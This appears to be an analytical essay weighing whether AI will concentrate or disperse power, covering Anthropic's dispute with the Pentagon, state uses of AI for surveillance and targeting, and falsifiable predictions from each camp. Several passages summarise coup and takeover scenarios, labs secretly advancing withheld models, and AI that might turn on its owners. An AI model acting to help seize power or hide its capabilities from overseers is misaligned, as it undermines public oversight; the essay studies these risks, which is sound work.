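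A week later, senior Pentagon official Emil Michael said the label still stood, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He may have meant the designation under review in Washington, or he may have been defying Lin. Either way, the ruling didn't oblige the Pentagon to keep buying from Anthropic. Outlook Business's *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that the Pentagon planned to finish phasing out the company's products by September 30.

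Anthropic won the argument about its punishment but lost the argument about how the military could use AI. OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, so the military could do without Claude. The diffusion camp can fairly say that competition kept a private company from dictating policy to an elected government, but the same competition also removed a limit on that government. A sole supplier's conditions would have counted for a great deal, whereas a government with three suppliers can choose the one with the least restrictive conditions. Dispersing power among companies can therefore add to the power of the state that buys from them, which the usual arguments about open markets rarely consider.

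A centralization author would also stress that only a few companies could have replaced Anthropic, and that a government can pressure each of them. But the dispute was about permission, and it doesn't show that the Pentagon had used Claude for either purpose Anthropic refused.

### Faces, benefit claims and targets

The better-documented uses of AI by governments mostly involve older and simpler systems than Claude. The best evidence on surveillance comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, matched local government purchases of facial-recognition systems with records of protest. Local authorities bought more of the technology after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts later developed more new products. In December 2020, Human Rights Watch analyzed a leaked list of more than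 2,000 detainees from Xinjiang whom a police data system had flagged, often for legal behavior.

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent childcare-benefit claims. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly demanded large repayments from thousands of families, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Harsh rules and stubborn officials caused much of the harm, but the software made it easier to suspect many people at once.

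In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants during the war. The report relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers with direct experience, who said that a person sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

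These cases give some support to the theory that AI lets rulers depend on fewer people. If the officers' account is right, a handful of analysts approved targets at a rate that would once have required a large staff. Soldiers still had to fly the aircraft, and Chinese police still had to make the arrests, so AI reduced the number of people needed to find targets but not the number needed to act against them. Because none of the three governments needed a frontier model, the cases are poor evidence that a few AI labs are gathering power. They are rather good evidence that cheap, widely available AI can strengthen a state against the people it governs.

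The diffusion camp can point to the Dutch case, where parliament, journalists and the affected parents exposed the abuse and brought down a government. Xinjiang had no comparable institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this difference, since they think institutions matter more than models. But countries with weak institutions are a problem for their camp, because AI spreads there with few of the safeguards their view relies on.

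### Claims about seizures of power

The best-known centralization writing on the subject is about what AI could do in the future. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar present coup scenarios, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process. None of these works claims that AI has already enabled anyone to seize a state.

Amodei and AI Now go further and say that power has already gathered in a few companies. They mean market position and influence, which may be unhealthy, but which the companies gained by selling products and raising money rather than through a coup.

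*AI-tocracy* describes the closest case in the record to a seizure of power. Chinese local governments that already held power bought an AI tool that helped them keep it. The case makes warnings of a seizure more plausible, because a tool that reduces protest would also help someone who had just taken over. It doesn't show that AI could replace the soldiers and officials a plotter would first have to win over.

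## What each side says would change its mind

Nobody can yet check whether someone will use AI to seize power, but readers can check whether the people who predict it or rule it out have said in advance what would prove them wrong. A few have, but for the rest, someone else has to infer a test from their arguments. They never agreed to that test, so if it goes against them, they can reply that they meant something else.

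### Concessions in their own words

The diffusion side makes the most explicit concession. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI take over AI research and soon surpass people at nearly everything. The essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), says that if someone develops and deploys "strong AGI" within the next decade, the view of AI as normal technology "has failed and/or is no longer useful". It defines strong AGI as systems that learn, adapt, act alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and that do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply.

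That sets a deadline of about 2035, but it would be hard to say whether the test had been met. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI depends on a system's surroundings as well as its design, so their framework might survive if strong AGI came gradually, through long contact with the real world. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they also argue that people may not know whether anyone has built AGI, even afterwards. The concession is about pace, so if five rival companies reached strong AGI in 2033 and one gave its weights away, the timetable would be wrong but the question of who holds power would still be open.

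In the same newsletter they tell readers not to change their minds over a disappointing release such as GPT-5, or over a breakthrough announced tomorrow, because their forecast of slow effects doesn't depend on either. They are more interested in when AI agents become capable enough to change a particular field, and they plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard project into a warning system that detects this. Each time it happens, they write, their claims about non-technical barriers would face a much more severe test. For example, if agents became good enough to process insurance claims, the theory would be supported if insurers took fifteen years to hand over the work and undermined if they took two.

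They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly. But they also say that their view is as much a prescription as a prediction, and that human choices could produce a very different future, including the one in *AI 2027*. They could therefore blame a failed forecast on those choices.

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave 2028, 2031 and 2031 as their median dates for strong AGI. By the time Kapoor and colleagues published the joint essay in November, the three had moved those dates to 2030, 2035 and 2033, because of events in between and improvements to their model. Kokotajlo has also conceded, in a podcast discussion with Narayanan or Kapoor, that his 2021 essay about 2026 mostly got the direction of social effects wrong, although its technical predictions held up well. Predicting who ends up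 with power also means predicting social effects.

On the centralization side, the fullest list of ways to be wrong comes from 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on how to do good with their careers. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks the risk among the most pressing problems in the world, then gives reasons why power might stay distributed anyway:

- Important abilities, such as persuasion or AI research, may have a low ceiling.
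- Automating AI research may produce only a weak feedback loop, so that no developer can keep a large lead.
- Voters, journalists and officials may defend the power they have, and existing institutions may redistribute the gains.
- People may distrust AI systems to do what their owners want, which would slow deployment and also deter plotters, since the AI might turn on them.

According to the profile, developers may also shift their spending from expensive training to letting a model compute for longer on each question. In the earlier cost formula, c = F/n + s, that would move money from F, which a leader spreads over all its users, to s, which every company pays per user. Economies of scale would then weaken, and more companies could reach the frontier.

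80,000 Hours also provides a measure, revenue as a share of world GDP, though it won't be very informative by 2028. It notes that no company earns as much as 1 percent of world GDP. Walmart, the largest by revenue, takes in about $680 billion, or 0.6 percent of $110 trillion. If Anthropic hits its 2028 revenue target of close to $200 billion, its share will be less than 0.2 percent.

Amodei concedes less. He says open weights "help some", but not enough, and he doesn't say how much help would change his mind, so he could hold the same view whether open models trail by two months or twelve.

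His colleague Sholto Douglas went further in denying the rumor about Anthropic. In *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应*, an article on the Chinese news site iFeng, 瓦砾村夫 (2026) quotes him calling AI the world's most competitive market, with all the largest companies trying to offer smarter and cheaper models. That description agrees with the diffusion camp's account of 2026. Douglas had a reason to stress competition, since his employer was preparing to sell shares and faced talk of monopoly. He also called economic concentration one of Anthropic's greatest worries, so he was not promising that the competition would last.

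On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel said that everything points to centralization unless AI progress slows or governments regulate very heavily. These exceptions make his forecast harder to disprove. If the two leading labs stall at a third of the world's compute after a wave of data-center bans, he can say that the trend was real and politics interrupted it. His forecast would clearly be wrong only if the labs were free to build and sell and still lost ground.

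Dwarkesh Patel admitted that it is easy to be wrong about the future by missing one effect that changes everything. He said somebody should take economies of scale seriously and work out what "a decentralized, broadly empowered future after AGI" would look like, and he plans to spend time on it himself. He is asking for an argument and names no measurement that would change his mind.

Baker, Sacks and LeCun have conceded very little. Baker thanked Douglas for "setting the record straight" about the rumor, and had already said on *All-In* that he probably wouldn't bet on Anthropic becoming the only private company. Neither remark concerns his view that regulation concentrates power, and according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026), he thinks Amodei has "lost the argument" about regulation. 高's account of Sacks's nine points includes no result that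 would persuade Sacks to accept a testing agency.

NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) quotes a November 22, 2026 post in which LeCun accuses Amodei of exaggerating AI's dangers since GPT-2 so that governments would outlaw open models and leave him in control. LeCun concedes nothing in the post, and because his accusation is about motive, no figure for compute or market share could refute it.

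### Tests their arguments imply

Baker's claim that regulation concentrates AI implies that AI should stay dispersed where governments leave it alone. The United States has been close to a test case. Congress had passed no general AI law by the autumn of 2026, and The Indian Express describes the Trump administration's approach as a series of ad hoc actions. Yet by Dylan Patel's estimates, the two leading labs' share of the world's compute kept growing that year. This counts against the strong claim that only regulation concentrates AI, but not against the weaker claim that regulation would make concentration worse.

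The weaker claim and Amodei's argument could be tested the same way, because they predict opposite results. Sacks expects mandatory testing to benefit the incumbents, although Kahn replies that licensing doesn't necessarily lead to regulatory capture and that plenty of industries thrive under safety rules. Amodei expects mandatory testing to help challengers. If a binding testing rule takes effect, one could compare how many independent companies are near the frontier before and after, and how far they trail. It would count against Amodei's view if the challengers fell further behind, and against Sacks's if they caught up. Neither man has proposed this comparison or agreed to abide by its result.

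The open-weights letter of July 2026 is harder to test. According to AI Central's *Cui Bono*, it warns that restricting open models would push development offshore and concentrate capability in a few providers. That prediction can be tested only if Washington imposes restrictions. If capability concentrates without them, the signatories can reply that they never claimed openness was enough to prevent it. A second letter, on behalf of 179 startups, made the bolder claim that American companies that depend on cheap alternatives need access to foreign open models to survive. If restrictions came and those companies switched suppliers without much trouble, that claim would look exaggerated.

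Douglas's denial implies a test of Anthropic's critics. He wrote that the same people say Anthropic has no moat, meaning nothing that keeps rivals out, and then say it could become the only company left. After a good copy of its product goes on sale, a company without a moat should soon lose customers' spending, while a future monopolist should keep it.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company can build strong AGI by scaling up language models in isolation, because it will need a feedback loop with the real world that limits the pace. This implies that if a lab kept a model from its customers for a year and the model still became much better at ordinary jobs, that would count heavily against them. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which tries to isolate the assumptions behind slow timelines, has a subtitle about the same issue, namely what follows if AGI can't come from an ivory tower.

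The opposing *AI 2027* side has also made a prediction with a deadline. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's response to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. If no such loop has started by the mid-2030s, the prediction will have failed, but that is too late to inform decisions made in 2028.

Dylan Patel's estimates for China imply another late test. Dwarkesh Patel concluded from them that the leading American lab in 2028 might have more compute, adjusted for chip quality, than all of China would have in 2029 or even 2030. Dylan Patel agreed, provided nothing slows the American labs, but added that China will catch up drastically in semiconductors if AI takes off more slowly. Dispersal between countries therefore becomes more likely the longer takeoff takes, even if dispersal between companies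 does not.

### Tests that outsiders propose

A reader commenting on the essay by Kapoor and colleagues asked what evidence over the next two or three years would move each side the most. As an example, the reader asked whether AI would count as normal technology if by 2027 it did 60 to 70 percent of the tasks in AI research but people still supplied the ideas.

A short calculation suggests that it might. If AI did a share a of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by at most

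1 / (1 − a)

If AI automated 60 percent of research and the rest continued at its old pace, research would go at most 2.5 times faster. The limit is about 3.3 times at 70 percent and 20 times at 95 percent. In the joint essay, both groups likewise expect that when AI automates one part of research, something else becomes the bottleneck, and progress accelerates but not dramatically. An announcement that AI does most of a lab's research would therefore be weak evidence for either group. Automation of the remaining few percent would be stronger evidence, but that part is also the hardest to measure.

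Narayanan and Kapoor make two precise predictions. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections, and they expect the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the critic oliviahelens, says both predictions have already been falsified or soon will be. A chatbot that wins debates wouldn't necessarily falsify the second prediction, which is about getting people to act against their own interests.

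oliviahelens also objects to their practice of comparing AI with people who are using AI, since any improvement in the machine then counts for the human as well. In chess, teams of a person and a computer were for some years said to beat the best computer alone. By about 2013, on oliviahelens's account, the person had become useless. The same comparison would make a good test in law or medicine, and it bears on concentration. If a lawyer with a model does no better than the model alone, lawyers have lost much of the bargaining power that the diffusion camp expects people to keep.

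### Six observations for 2027 and 2028

The table below lists each side's predictions and who made them. "Inferred" marks a prediction that nobody has stated and that only follows from an argument. The results in the last two columns are suggestions, and neither camp has agreed to them.

| Observation | Centralization side | Diffusion side | Would embarrass the centralization side | Would embarrass the diffusion side |
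|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability lag on private tests | Followers come within months but not level (Amodei) | Free models stay close enough to compete (inferred from the open letter) | An open model leads in several fields for six months | The lag passes a year without any restriction on open models |
| Two largest labs' share of compute | Half of new compute by the end of 2027, most usable compute by the end of 2028 (Dylan Patel) | Many buyers remain (inferred from Baker) | Under a third of new compute in 2028, with no new limits on building | Over half of the total, with hosts of open models priced out |
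| Gap between internal and released models | Six months in a fast takeoff (Dylan Patel) | A model kept from the world gains little (inferred from Narayanan and Kapoor) | Independent testers find gaps of only a few weeks | A withheld model gets much better at ordinary jobs |
| Revenue per megawatt against compute cost | $70–80 million against under $20 million for most compute, end of 2027 (Dylan Patel) | Copies push revenue toward cost (inferred from DeLong) | Revenue stays near cost for a year while labs sell their best models | The margin widens although good copies are on sale |
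| Adoption outside technology firms | Gradual until strong AGI (Kapoor and colleagues, for the *AI 2027* authors) | Gradual for decades (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Firms adopt deeply, through many suppliers, and keep the gains | Hospitals and law firms hand over core work within two years |
| Governments' success in constraining labs | Rules can bind leaders and spare challengers (Amodei) | Approval rules protect incumbents (高, for Sacks) | Binding rules arrive and challengers fall back | Binding rules arrive and challengers catch up |

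Nearly all the numbers on the centralization side come from one analyst, and the diffusion side offers hardly any. This makes the centralization camp's errors easier to spot, but it doesn't mean that camp is wrong more often.

The revenue test requires agreement on which compute to count. Patel gave his $70–80 million as an average "blended across the company". If he meant all of a lab's compute, Anthropic is far short of it, because its accounts for the third quarter of 2026 imply roughly $17–26 million. If he meant only the compute that serves customers, he says Anthropic has already reached $50 million. Dwarkesh Patel thought even the higher figure was low, and said he could see it stopping at $100 million only if progress or deployment slowed.

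The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If a lab earns $80 million from each megawatt serving customers, its average across all its compute is $32 million per megawatt when 40 percent of that compute serves customers, and $20 million when 25 percent does. The average falls in this case because the lab has moved chips into research, which the centralization camp considers the more worrying use. Only the figure for compute serving customers tests whether copies are reducing the leader's income.

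Outsiders can't see the gap between internal and released models unless a lab tells them. The joint essay says that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and that news of the latest capabilities should flow quickly from companies to the public. Without such disclosure, a small visible gap could mean either that labs release everything or that they are hiding something.

That gap also affects how to judge a government's success. Dwarkesh Patel worries about a government in 2030 that makes a lab wait six months before releasing each model, while the lab uses it internally to build the next. If self-improvement were under way, the public's models could fall behind by an amount that would take years to make up at today's pace. The rule would look like a constraint but widen the lab's lead. Dylan Patel expects governments to limit internal use as well, which Dwarkesh Patel said would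 be ideal. Dylan Patel says regulation could stop the trend, but that depends largely on whether the rules cover internal use.

Because both groups of authors expect slow adoption for now, only fast adoption would be informative, and a survey that asks whether people use AI won't reliably detect it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. They also note that less than 1 percent of ChatGPT users were using its "thinking" models on a given day almost a year after their release. Those figures are old now, but they show what to count in 2028, such as the share of diagnoses or contracts in which a model did the main work. Rapid adoption would also split the diffusion camp,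 because it would embarrass Narayanan and Kapoor but delight Baker, who wants AI distributed as widely as possible.

### Results that fit both readings

A result supports one reading over another only if that reading made it more likely. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × P(result if centralizing) / P(result if diffusing)

Suppose someone starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1. If both readings give a 95 percent chance that AI prices will fall, the ratio of those chances is 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 1 after prices fall. Suppose instead that this person thinks the two labs have a 60 percent chance of taking more than half of all new compute in 2028 if the centralization reading is right, and a 20 percent chance if the diffusion reading is right. If the labs do so, the odds become 3 to 1 in favor of centralization. The percentages are invented, but they show why the amount of news about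 a trend is a poor guide to its value as evidence.

Both camps expect prices to fall, the diffusion camp because rivals copy the leader and the centralization camp because the leader's own costs per user fall. Douglas, who works for a company that many accuse of wanting a monopoly, hopes AI will cut the cost of everything to the cost of energy. Falling prices would therefore help decide between the camps only alongside data on profit margins. If the best models got cheaper and the labs' margins on serving them shrank, that would suggest competition was lowering prices.

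User growth does not settle the question either. Scott (2026) argues in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that two apparently contradictory letters from the AI industry point toward the same future. If he is right, AI could gain another billion users without any change in who owns it.

A crash in AI investment would not immediately show that the diffusion camp was right. Dylan Patel named slower progress as something that could restore a balance of power, which would support that camp. But Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like the ones in railroad history could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The compute that failed companies had bought would still exist, so the effect of the crash would only be clear from who owned that compute a couple of years later.

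Benchmark scores will settle little between Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* authors. They all thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't think high scores make the underlying job easy to automate. Failures won't settle much either, because nobody in either group would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Some of them spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

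Both groups predict that AI will still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and both could be proved wrong. oliviahelens points to an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Whether that counts as independent discovery depends on how much of the work people did, including choosing the problem and checking the proof.
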